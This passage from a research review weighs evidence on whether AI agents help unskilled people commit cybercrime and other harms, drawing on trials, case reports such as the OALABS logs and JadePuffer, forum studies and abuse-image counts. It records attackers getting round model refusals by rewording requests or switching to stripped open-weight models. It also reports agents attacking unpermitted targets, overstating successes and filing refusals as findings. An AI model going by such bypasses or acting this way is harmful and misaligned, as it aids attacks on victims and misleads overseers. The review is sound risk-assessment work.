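| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked machines they had no permission to test | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

A beginner who started this agent and left it running might therefore report more weaknesses than the average experienced tester working without AI. But the agent did not get past the outer machines to the internal network, where a real attacker would expect most of the valuable data to be. It kept working on one system that offered no way in. One of the testers had the same trouble, told the agent to try a different system, and got in.

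It is unclear how much expertise such interventions need. When the agent told one tester that it had exhausted every option, he asked it to look further, and it found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. Anybody can tell an agent to keep trying, but it takes experience to notice that an attempt is taking suspiciously long, as a third tester did. Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher, although testers also have more decisions to make when an attack is going well. Yu and colleagues did not include beginners, so their results cannot be used to tell how much of the gain would remain for them.

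The agent tended to stray outside the permitted targets. For a criminal, this could widen the attack, but it could also draw attention when he wanted to stay unnoticed. The agent also overstated some successes, and reviewers rejected a quarter of the findings submitted by testers who used AI. An untrained attacker would have no reviewers to tell him which apparent successes were real.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) examines novice learning with an agent in hacking exercises. It is a small case study with no control group, so it cannot measure uplift. The literature still lacks the experiment that would matter most, a randomised trial in which people with no technical training direct a current agent against a defended network.

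### Malice, time and open-weight models

The volunteers in these experiments had no wish to hurt anyone. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the trial. A person with a grievance or a large debt might work much harder, or might be too disorganised to attend 39 sessions. The average result is also weak evidence about exceptional people. If AI enabled one novice in a thousand to make a pathogen, a trial with 77 people in the AI group would most likely include none, but a country with many thousands of science students could have several.

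Participants also had less time than a real attacker might have. Most had hours, and even those in the laboratory had only eight weeks, with no study allowed outside the sessions. Somebody who kept going for a year could repeat failed steps and learn from them, and small advantages from a chatbot on early steps might then add up. But the laboratory participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a lone attacker would lack, and they never had to connect the tasks into a complete procedure. Some of these differences made success less likely than in a real attempt and others made it more likely, so the 5.2% who completed the core tasks is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a real attempt.

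The trials that found little or no effect from leading models mostly used closed models. An attacker using an open model with its safeguards removed would meet no refusals, but the model would be some months behind the best available. Active Site switched off the safety classifiers, so its trial is a fair guide to the effect of such a model with the same ability. In RAND's trial, the models' refusals make it harder to tell how much they were capable of.

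Trials also take so long that the models are out of date by the time anyone reads the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift for a new model from its benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = (β₁ × score on benchmark 1) + (β₂ × score on benchmark 2) + ...

Researchers would estimate each β, the weight of a benchmark, from earlier trials with people. They would then run new trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift passed a preset level. The idea is sensible, but very few trials exist from which to estimate the weights. In biology, the benchmarks that models do well on have so far poorly predicted what novices achieve in a laboratory. In computer intrusion, the move from chatbots to agents changed how scores relate to what a user can achieve. An agent that can complete the whole task leaves much less for a novice to get wrong, so a formula fitted to the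 chatbot trials of 2025 would probably have missed the jump that RAND saw in April 2026.

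## Case reports of low-skilled people who used AI agents

Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, the people in case reports had real targets. In 2026, several of them left enough records for investigators to see which work they had done themselves and which they had left to AI. Case reports have no control group, so they cannot measure uplift. All the cases here involve computer crime or related abuse, and none involves biology.

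### From ChaosGPT to working agents

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It was built on Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's closed models in a loop to work towards a goal. The user had to install the program and connect it to an OpenAI account, and the software did everything else. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most powerful nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter and tried to recruit another agent, which refused. The attempt had no further effect. The case became known because ChaosGPT's creator published videos of it running.

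It was a stunt, but it shows that free scaffolding and people willing to give it a malicious goal already existed in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to do much. Three years later, a man in Ethiopia gave his agents instructions nearly as vague, and they broke into many companies.

### Fourteen companies and a curriculum vitae

The man worked from somebody else's server. Its owner noticed the intrusion, copied his working files and passed them to OALABS, a security research group. In June 2026, OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reported that the files contained more than 1,000 sessions with the agent programs Claude Code and Codex, and evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies. Both programs ran on the server, so their logs contained the man's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. OALABS had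 Claude write a program to sort the material because there was so much of it.

Claude did most of the work, using Opus 4.5, a closed model at least one generation behind the best available. Codex, using GPT-5.2-Codex, had a smaller role. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes that role as research, reviewing reports and checking the server. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker preferred to give vague instructions, sometimes only a couple of words long. Claude worked out which services a company had exposed, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected the data. After each success, it drafted a report estimating the stolen data's value.

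The attacker had some technical skill. He could manage remote servers, and he knew enough professional security-testing terminology to pass his requests off as legitimate. He also knew that other people's agents were worth stealing. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. An intruder got into the developer's server on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later the entire installation was on a machine the attacker controlled. His files contained other stolen installations, so he probably did this regularly. But according to the logs, Claude was also involved in the February break-in, so it is hard to say how much of the theft he could have done alone. Because the installation was stolen, an identity check on the account holder would presumably have led Anthropic to the developer, one of the attacker's victims.

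The companies' safeguards blocked him ten times in those sessions, nine times in Claude and once in Codex. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, a question that honest security testers have no reason to ask. He usually got around them by rewording the request. The count covers only formal policy blocks, not refusals in ordinary replies, so there may have been more than ten refusals, but they evidently did not stop him. OALABS was also blocked several times while building its program to analyse his logs. One of its researchers argues against stricter refusals for this reason, and thinks less restrictive models such as Kimi could probably have done the same work for the attacker.

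The agents eventually gave him a list of ways to profit from the data, but nothing in the logs confirms that he earned any money. He may have, since he could have sold the data or collected a ransom without using an agent. Still, the case comes close to the order Calvin imagined, to make money by any means necessary. The man left the method and even the business plan to the model, and the only step with no sign of success is making money, which normally requires dealing with other people.

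He also gave the agents identifying information, which Claude Code saved on a server whose owner had good reason to inspect it. He asked Claude to improve his curriculum vitae, which gave his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address. From this and other evidence, OALABS concluded that he was a young man in Addis Ababa.

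### AI in place of a programmer

In other cases, the offender mainly needed someone to write software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a UK-based seller of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment for restoring them. The seller had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and charged between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic judged that, without Claude, this person could not write or fix the encryption or the parts that hide the software from security programs. The seller did know how to market a product and what to ask Claude for next, and the ransomware grew more advanced over time.

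Anthropic found this case among its own users and banned the account. The company describes the ransomware as capable but names no buyers or victims, so the harm is unknown. If the ransomware sold, its buyers needed even less skill than the seller and did not need AI.

The headings in Anthropic's report can make offenders sound less skilled than they were. It lists one case under "no-code malware", although the Russian-speaking developer knew the inner workings of Windows well. In the report's most prominent case, a criminal used Claude Code to attack at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. Claude decided how to get into networks and which data to take, but the criminal had given it a guide to his preferred methods that a novice could not have written.

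The best evidence of people who depended on AI daily concerns North Koreans who take remote programming jobs under false identities. They asked Claude what simple lines of code meant and seemed unable to write a professional email without it, yet they kept their jobs. But their circumstances were unusually favourable, because a government supported them and an employer told them what to do next and whether the result was acceptable.

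According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. A firewall controls the traffic that enters and leaves a network. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in these devices. Their owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step.

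The attacker used AI services to plan the attacks and write the software for them, including programs that searched for devices and sorted the stolen settings. Amazon thought that so much software would normally have indicated a well-resourced team. Inside some networks, the attacker obtained complete databases of login details and then targeted the backups, as criminals often do before deploying ransomware.

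Amazon calls the attacker "unsophisticated" in its opening summary but formally rates the attacker's skill as "low-to-medium". The attacker could run standard attack tools and automate routine jobs, and so was a script kiddie rather than somebody with no training. When a plan did not fit what was actually on the network, the attacker could not fix the failed code or think of another route. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems that their owners had updated or closed off. The attacker usually moved on to an easier target, which was enough to do a lot of damage because 600 firewalls were open to anyone who guessed a password. Amazon could read the notes because the attacker had left them unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach.

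### JadePuffer

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware operation that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. It named the operator JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered one server through a known flaw and then attacked a second, which held a company's production databases. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with entire databases, and left a ransom note.

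The evidence that an AI agent did this is strong. Its code was full of comments explaining why it had chosen each target. After one failed login, it wrote a 15-line correction in 31 seconds, too fast for a person to have found the fault and written the fix.

The attack made little sense as extortion, however, because the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it. The Bitcoin payment address in the note appears as an example in programmers' documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address belongs to a wallet with hundreds of transactions, and Clark cannot rule out that the operator controlled it.

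*The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who stresses that a person was still directing the agent and takes these mistakes as a sign of an amateur. That is plausible, but nobody has identified the operator, and the mistakes are in code that the agent wrote. A skilled operator who failed to check that code would have produced the same useless ransom note.

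Other signs suggest that the operator had more ability. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal, so the operator may have obtained it some other way. After publishing its findings, Sysdig saw JadePuffer return to the first server with a considerably better tool. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig said that somebody with no ransomware skills "could potentially" do the same. Her forecast is about other people, and JadePuffer's own skill remains unknown.

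### How much the offender's own skill mattered

Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, has the widest collection of such cases. It gathered chat logs and working files that offenders had exposed by mistake, and in August 2026 it published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which assesses the skill of many of the offenders individually. The paper concludes that novices could get AI to build malicious tools that worked to some extent, but could not improve them much. Experts got far more from the same kind of help.

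One person who understood little about programming asked a model for software to flood targets with internet traffic. They already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model started to object as the purpose became obvious, but it had already delivered a basic version. After that, they had to argue with the model over every fix. Another apparent beginner kept demanding that a model find serious flaws in companies' systems, without knowing where it should look, and the model often asked for proof of permission.

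Some attacks by more experienced people also failed. A Brazilian with junior-to-intermediate security skills had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none of them worked. A Chinese-speaking operator's AI assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions and gained access to recordings from private cameras, but it failed to take over a server.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who used AI to turn public information about a software flaw into a system that scanned 9,180 machines and collected data from 54. The article reports Cisco Talos' rating of the hacker as a novice-to-intermediate software developer, but omits that Talos also rated the same person an intermediate operator of systems and attacks. The hacker could assemble a huge list of targets, run fast scanners and organise the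 results, so AI only had to fill a gap in this person's skills.

Evidence of income is rare. Cisco Talos confirmed payments to a Turkish-speaking operator who had installed cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers, up to 582 of which were connected at once. The operator constantly used AI to run servers, but the recovered conversations do not connect AI to the mining software. AI may therefore have contributed little to the best-documented profit in the collection.

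### Two systems that individuals built

Most of these offenders used agent programs without modifying them. If his story is true, a young man in the Philippines built a much more elaborate network of agents and ran it on free accounts. *Respect to the Man Chasing AI Immortality*, published in April 2026 by MuleRun, a company that rents out AI agents, reports that he registered 2,256 MuleRun accounts over eight months and also used ten other AI platforms. He estimated that the computing he got for free was worth $5,000 to $10,000 a month.

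One agent managed the system. It could rewrite the network's programs and instructions but not the model itself, and it left notes for its successor when its account ran out of credit. By the time MuleRun investigated, the system had gone through 219 of these managers. When MuleRun closed many of the accounts one morning, the man was asleep, and the manager rationed the remaining credit and changed how it handed out work.

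The network did little harm for its size. Other agents, up to 50 at a time, carried out research tasks he had set, such as summarising AI news, collecting the sayings of the influencer Andrew Tate and looking for more free computing. About 70% of these agents refused their assignments. The system then filed many of the refusals as research findings and gave some of them high quality scores. MuleRun noticed a surge in registrations and was able to understand the whole arrangement because he had stored the passwords of 887 accounts in a database that anyone could open.

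In a cover story that he had prepared in case anyone asked, the man said that he could not code and had told the AI what he wanted. MuleRun found the cover story but doubts this claim because the system was so complex. MuleRun's article is not a very reliable source, since it is written in the voice of an AI agent on an "entirely fictional" security team and gives slightly different account totals in different places. The open database is some evidence for the man's claim, because experienced programmers make that mistake only rarely.

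In *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, September 2026), an engineer describes how about 100 agents, using public models on rented hardware, took over five of his accounts in five hours, though none of his most important ones.

### Which models the offenders used

The table leaves out the engineer because he attacked only himself. It also leaves out the people in Cisco Talos' collection because the model each person used is usually not identified.

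| Person | What they could do themselves | Models | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator of ChaosGPT | Install and connect a program | Closed | The creator's own videos |
| Man in the OALABS case | Manage servers, steal agent installations | Closed | A victim copied his files |
| Ransomware seller | Market software and direct its development | Closed | Anthropic found the account |
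| Firewall attacker | Run standard attack tools | Closed and open-weight | An exposed server |
| JadePuffer | Unknown | Unknown | Probably a decoy server |
| Man in the MuleRun case | Disputed | Closed and open-weight | Mass registrations and an open database |

Three of the six used only closed models, two had access to both closed and open-weight models, and the model in the remaining case is unknown. None is known to have relied on open-weight models alone or to have run one on rented compute. Amazon says only that the firewall attacker used at least two commercial services. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* identifies DeepSeek and Claude among them. The man in the MuleRun case planned to move to an open-weight model on a free cloud machine, but MuleRun shut down his accounts before he did. The offenders described by Cisco Talos also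 used mostly closed models, according to Axios.

The clearest exception in that collection is a Spanish-speaking operator whose agent ran on OpenClaw. The first model refused to look for weaknesses in other people's apps, so the operator switched to an "uncensored" one that agreed to do it. The second model was most likely an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, but Cisco Talos does not say which one it was or where it ran. The agent then copied a database with details of more than 1,300 users. The operator had given the agent a detailed methodology and a permanent memory, which does not look like a beginner's work. The attacker in Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* ran an agent on DeepSeek and also seems skilled, having built a system to collect and rank newly published flaws.

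Walton told Axios in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models demand expertise and computing resources. This is a good explanation of why few people run large models themselves. It explains less well why hackers use open-weight models less in general, because an inference provider supplies both the expertise and the hardware. Perhaps offenders had little reason to switch, since closed models usually complied when somebody lied about the purpose of a request, and a stolen account costs the thief nothing.

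The cases also predate the best open-weight models. The man in the OALABS case was using Opus 4.5 by February 2026, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 has since matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated company network. Somebody starting today could download a model roughly as good at intrusion as the one used in the 14 breaches.

### Who gets caught

Investigators mostly learned about these people because the offenders were careless. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an operation that carried out more than 900 successful attacks with help from Claude Code and was also discovered through an exposed server. Offenders who leave little evidence rarely appear in such reports, so low-skilled attackers may seem clumsier than they are. But people whose agents never broke into anything are also largely missing, since they have no victims to report them. Their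 absence may make agents look more useful to beginners than they are, and nobody can calculate a success rate from the reported cases.

The choice of model also affects who gets caught. An AI company can investigate only its own customers, so Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 covered only Claude accounts. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine leaves no log with any provider. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 offenders use closed models and 100 run open-weight models themselves, and investigators find 20 of the first group but only two of the second. Published reports would then describe ten times as many closed-model cases, although both were equally common.

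flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a commentary on the OALABS case, takes this argument further and asserts that an attacker with a local model "leaves nothing". The case itself suggests otherwise. OALABS got its logs from the hacked server, where the agent programs had saved them, and received none from Anthropic or OpenAI. An agent program that saves its sessions will do so whichever model it uses. If the man had connected Claude Code to an open-weight model, as Yu and colleagues did in their experiment, the server's owner would have found much the same files. Running the model himself would have spared him the provider's scrutiny but not the consequences of leaving his work on a stranger's computer.

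For the same reason, finding Claude Code on an attacker's machine does not prove that the attacker used Claude. OALABS could name the models because the logs recorded them, but Sysdig had only the commands that JadePuffer's agent sent to its targets. Sysdig seems to have recorded those commands on a decoy server, since Clark mentions text planted for the agent to read. A decoy can detect attackers using any model, including one that runs on a laptop, but it may not reveal which model they used.

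Investigators may also mistake novices for professionals. In October 2026 a researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker spend a few thousand dollars to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). A campaign of that size would once have suggested a skilled team. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) warns that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. A beginner who made no obvious mistakes and whose agent did competent work could easily be on record as an expert.

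## Counts, forum studies and predictions

Case reports don't show how many other people have tried the same thing. To find out, researchers read what offenders write to one another, scan the internet for computers running AI models, and count abusive images, software flaws and terrorist plots. These methods cover thousands of people but reveal little about what each person could have done without AI. Most of the evidence is about computer crime, and hardly any is about biology. The longest record of untrained people misusing public models concerns sexual images.

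### What offenders tell one another

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels where people discuss hacking, fraud and other ways to make money. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched it for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and read 3,203 closely. They chose 600 of those at random or by topic and used a language model to pick the rest.

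Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from "dark AI" services, chatbots supposedly built for crime, or had built working tools with them. Several sellers offered such services, but most of the discussion consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future. The apparent makers of one service admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. People who could already program did save time with AI, mostly on ordinary software and often in their legitimate jobs. One forum member explained that without knowing some programming, you cannot tell which part of the code broke or even ask the model to fix it.

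Hughes and colleagues think AI made so little difference because technical skill was not the main obstacle. A beginner could already copy a script or rent an attack as a service, and the harder parts were finding customers, avoiding detection and getting paid. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to petty crime, where a coding assistant mostly replaces scripts and services that were already cheap or free. It also counts against Schneier's view that a lack of skill has held people back, at least for crimes that people can commit with ready-made kits. It is less relevant to moving through a company's network, which takes judgement that no kit supplies.

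AI caught on in trades that already relied on volume, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts and romance fraud. The returns were small, often a few hundred dollars a week, and people still spent hours editing the output. AI was also hurting some of these trades. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some romance scammers thought that potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots.

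Hughes and colleagues later extended the collection to July 10, 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads. By then forum members were using Claude widely for programming. Beginners complained that getting anything useful still took expertise, and people announced finished programs, then complained that they could not make money from them. The man who broke into 14 companies also seems to have had trouble making money.

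The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years. The researchers read only 575 threads from the extended sample, 548 of them picked by a language model. They had already found that selecting threads this way misrepresents the forums, because it favours long discussions of AI programming. But this bias should make successful uses of AI easier to find, so it does not explain why they found so few.

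The bigger weakness is that anyone can join these forums, and successful offenders may keep quiet or talk elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would have started selling tools or guides based on it, and they found no such market. That argument is good for chatbots but weaker for agents, because an ordinary subscription already provides a capable agent. When people on the forums asked for custom AI bots, others generally told them to use the big companies' products. A beginner with an agent may also need a forum less, although Hughes and colleagues point out that newcomers go there for company and status as well as knowledge.

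The data also end too early to settle the question. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only weeks before July 10, and GLM-5.3 after that date. From late 2024, forum members complained that tricks for getting round the mainstream models' restrictions soon stopped working, and that the open-weight alternatives were slower and much worse. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards were putting beginners off. This may no longer be true now that the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones.

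### What security companies report

Security companies watch some of the more private forums as well as attacks on their customers. In June 2026, a week after GLM-5.2 came out, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told reporters that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its restrictions. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* also reports his view that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had found in real use was not very good, and that the skill needed to use AI on a large scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

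In August, analysts from Google and Accenture said at the Black Hat security conference that criminal and state-aligned groups were turning to open-weight models to escape the safeguards on closed ones. According to Cybersecurity Dive, John Hultquist of Google asked why an attacker would work in a place "where you could potentially be observed", and Ryan Whelan of Accenture said that the "barriers to entry" were falling. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how many groups have switched. It also concerns organised groups, which could presumably run a large model without much help.

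Google sells closed models and security services, and Accenture sells security advice. Hughes and colleagues warn that security vendors have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major trend. Baker's doubts deserve some extra weight because his employer would gain more from alarm.

### Model servers open to strangers

People who run open-weight models themselves leave no records with an AI company, but some of their machines are visible from the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps the internet, looked for computers running one popular free program for hosting models. Over 293 days, it found 175,108 in 130 countries that accepted connections from anywhere. An earlier academic study, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), tested a sample of 384 such services.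 Without requiring a password, 220 generated text and 289 listed the models they held.

A stranger who finds such a server can use its processors without an account or payment. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation this way while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the servers also advertised models that could use tools, so a stranger might be able to make those models take actions as well as generate text.

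Fewer machines are available at any one time than the total of 175,108 suggests. More than a third turned up only once. About 23,000 accounted for most of the activity, and roughly 5,000 were both capable and online most of the time. The machines also ran small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 has more than 50 times as many. Such small models can write a fraudulent email, but they are a poor substitute for the models that did well in tests of intrusion.

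The researchers found at least 201 servers, about one in 900, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its restrictions. The count is a minimum because they could read the instructions on only some machines. By a looser measure, roughly 7.5% of the deployments they could examine had settings that might help with fraud, data theft or similar harm. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, who compares the situation to an iceberg and calls some of the use "obviously criminal".

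Any estimate of hidden misuse is a guess. A scan for exposed servers finds machines and their settings, not what people do with them, and somebody may remove a model's restrictions to write fiction or test a company's defences. The scan also misses every model on a computer properly closed to outside access, where a careful offender would keep one. The number of exposed servers is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on misuse. It does show that very many people can install and run a small open-weight model, but not that they could manage a large one.

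### Sexual images made without consent

Image abuse provides the clearest evidence of what happens when harmful use needs almost no skill. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied image models altered to depict a particular real person. On one public repository, they counted 34,439 variants tagged "celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

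Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 variants of two popular image models by hand. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to imitate real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Many variants had labels that suggested they were meant for sexual images, though not all were. The researchers found no sign that any of the women had agreed.

Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a variant with the celebrity tag, and a single account had uploaded 975 variants. On average, each uploader's variants had been downloaded more than 5,000 times. Tse and colleagues describe the same division between a few makers and many users for stripped language models. For images, this division already existed on a large scale by 2024.

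Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and worked only from the descriptions and statistics on the repositories, so they cannot say how many abusive images people made. One download may have led to none or to thousands, and one person may account for many downloads. The count also excludes variants that people shared privately.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds online child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, counts the images themselves. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the totals for 2025, and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports that contained such material. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* gives the figures for the first half of 2026. A dash in the table means that these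 sources give no figure.

| Realistic AI-generated material found by IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | – |
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | – |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Still images | About 7,030 | 4,512 | 6,310 |

The two approximate figures follow from IWF's statement that the combined total rose by 14% in 2025. Growth that year was 14% for all items, 154% for reports and more than 260-fold for videos. The number of still images seems to have fallen by about a third, but the monthly average in the first half of 2026 was 2.8 times that of 2025. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), citing The Guardian, notes that the new figure covers still images only, so it should not be compared with the 8,029.

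IWF counts only what its analysts find and assess, so a change in where they look could move the totals. One report may contain a single picture or hundreds. The counts also do not show who made the material or with which model. IWF has no product to promote, but it does campaign for compulsory safety testing of AI models. Still, the rise from 13 videos in one year to 3,443 in the next is too large for a change in searching habits alone to explain.

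Children are also reporting more faked images. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps under-18s remove sexual pictures of themselves received 420 reports of images the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

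Untrained people took up image abuse much sooner than computer intrusion because it is easier to hand over to a model. The user can see at once whether an image has worked, nobody is defending the target, the job takes one step instead of dozens, and the offender does not need to make money from the result. The record of image abuse therefore shows how far misuse spreads once a model does nearly all the work, but it does not predict how far misuse will spread in intrusion or biology, where other obstacles remain.

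The problem extends beyond open-weight models. In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, made so many sexualised images of real people that there were calls to ban the platform. In 2023, by contrast, a seller on one of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied was charging a dollar for each fake nude. They infer that safeguards had made such images hard enough to produce that people would pay for them, and suggest tracking the price to see whether safeguards still work.

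### Recorded and exploited software flaws

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. This figure does not measure how many people exploit the flaws. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, much the same share as before. Clubic reported these figures in November in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

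A steady share may sound reassuring, but it is a share of a much larger total:

exploited flaws = recorded flaws × share exploited

If the 2026 total had just passed 100,000 recorded flaws, 1.4% of it would be about 1,400. The 2025 total could then have been at most about 50,000, and 1.4% of that is 700. Attackers therefore used about twice as many different flaws in 2026, and defenders had about twice as many urgent repairs to make. The 2026 figure may still grow, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in November.

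Much of the increase in recorded flaws is good news, because companies can fix a flaw only after someone finds it. But the share of flaws that were exploited stayed about the same, which suggests that attackers kept pace. That share should have fallen if AI had mainly helped defenders find obscure flaws that attackers would have ignored. The figures cannot show whether attackers used AI to keep pace, or whether any of them were beginners. A flaw that one government team used once counts the same as a flaw that a thousand novices used every day. VulnCheck also sells information about vulnerabilities, so it benefits when its customers are worried about more of them.

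### Warnings about Mythos and what followed

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said "it would be an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. Lambert collected these statements in October when he revisited his claim that a leak of Mythos would have been more or less fine. He based that claim on how little seemed to have changed in the month or so since Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

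A month is a short time to look for evidence. In the OALABS case, an intruder broke into the web developer's server at the start of February 2026, and the public did not learn of it until June. A beginner who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September might not appear in any report before the new year.

Another weakness of the comparison with April is that selected defenders had been using Mythos for months to find flaws in critical software by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before defenders had done most of that work. A quiet September cannot show that a leak in April would have been harmless. It is at least as consistent with Toner's view that a few months of preparation help.

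A run of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October", then strained the companies that respond to attacks. Lambert kept his argument but gave more credit to those who had predicted a new period of instability, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software. So far, he writes, the chaos has affected only people who run large digital products, although that could change.

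The largest theft of that month, in which hackers took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is weak evidence about untrained attackers. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November, and state hackers are not novices. Lambert also notes that such exchanges were losing money to hackers long before this.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and gains if customers and governments regard free rivals as dangerous, while Z.ai, Moonshot AI and other companies that publish their models gain if people think the danger is exaggerated. Lambert favours open models and thinks they provide balance, but he publicly revised his claim within weeks. Anthropic's warning that the outcome "could be severe" is hard to refute, because a mild outcome would not contradict it. The testable part of the warning came true about four months later, when a downloadable model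 came close to Mythos in building exploits.

### Terrorist plots

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use the internet, had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases are more serious than most of the evidence on misuse because they involve actual violence, but they do not show that AI caused the deaths. An attacker may have asked a chatbot for something he could have found through a search engine, or may already have had a workable plan.

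The list probably omits many cases, because investigators have to recover the conversations and someone has to make them public. But as more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used one even if it made no difference to them. Showing that chatbots help attackers would therefore take more than a growing count. It would need a comparison, such as how often similar attackers who didn't use AI carried out their plans. Tech Against Terrorism tests AI models itself and wants developers to do the same before release, so it has a stake in how seriously people take the problem.

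*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups avoid experiments because failure wastes scarce money and can expose their members. Guns and bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade, and they remain cheap and dependable. AI can help an inexperienced person plan, but many attacks fail because the attacker panics or makes a practical mistake. CSIS therefore expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", and thinks AI will matter most in areas such as propaganda, recruitment and operational support. It is similarly cautious about biological attacks, where laboratory skill, materials and equipment remain major constraints.

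Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this reasoning but concludes that if terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to obtain, a model stripped of its safeguards would suit them well. They can run it on a private computer, where no company can see what they ask it. This is a persuasive account of which tool they would choose, but it does not address the point about panic and practical mistakes, which a model that never refuses cannot prevent.

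The 30 cases are compatible with CSIS's prediction, since a small improvement across many would-be attackers would produce a list like this. But the prediction is based mainly on the past behaviour of terrorist groups, and it fits lone attackers less well because they have no organisation to protect and no cautious leader to overrule them.

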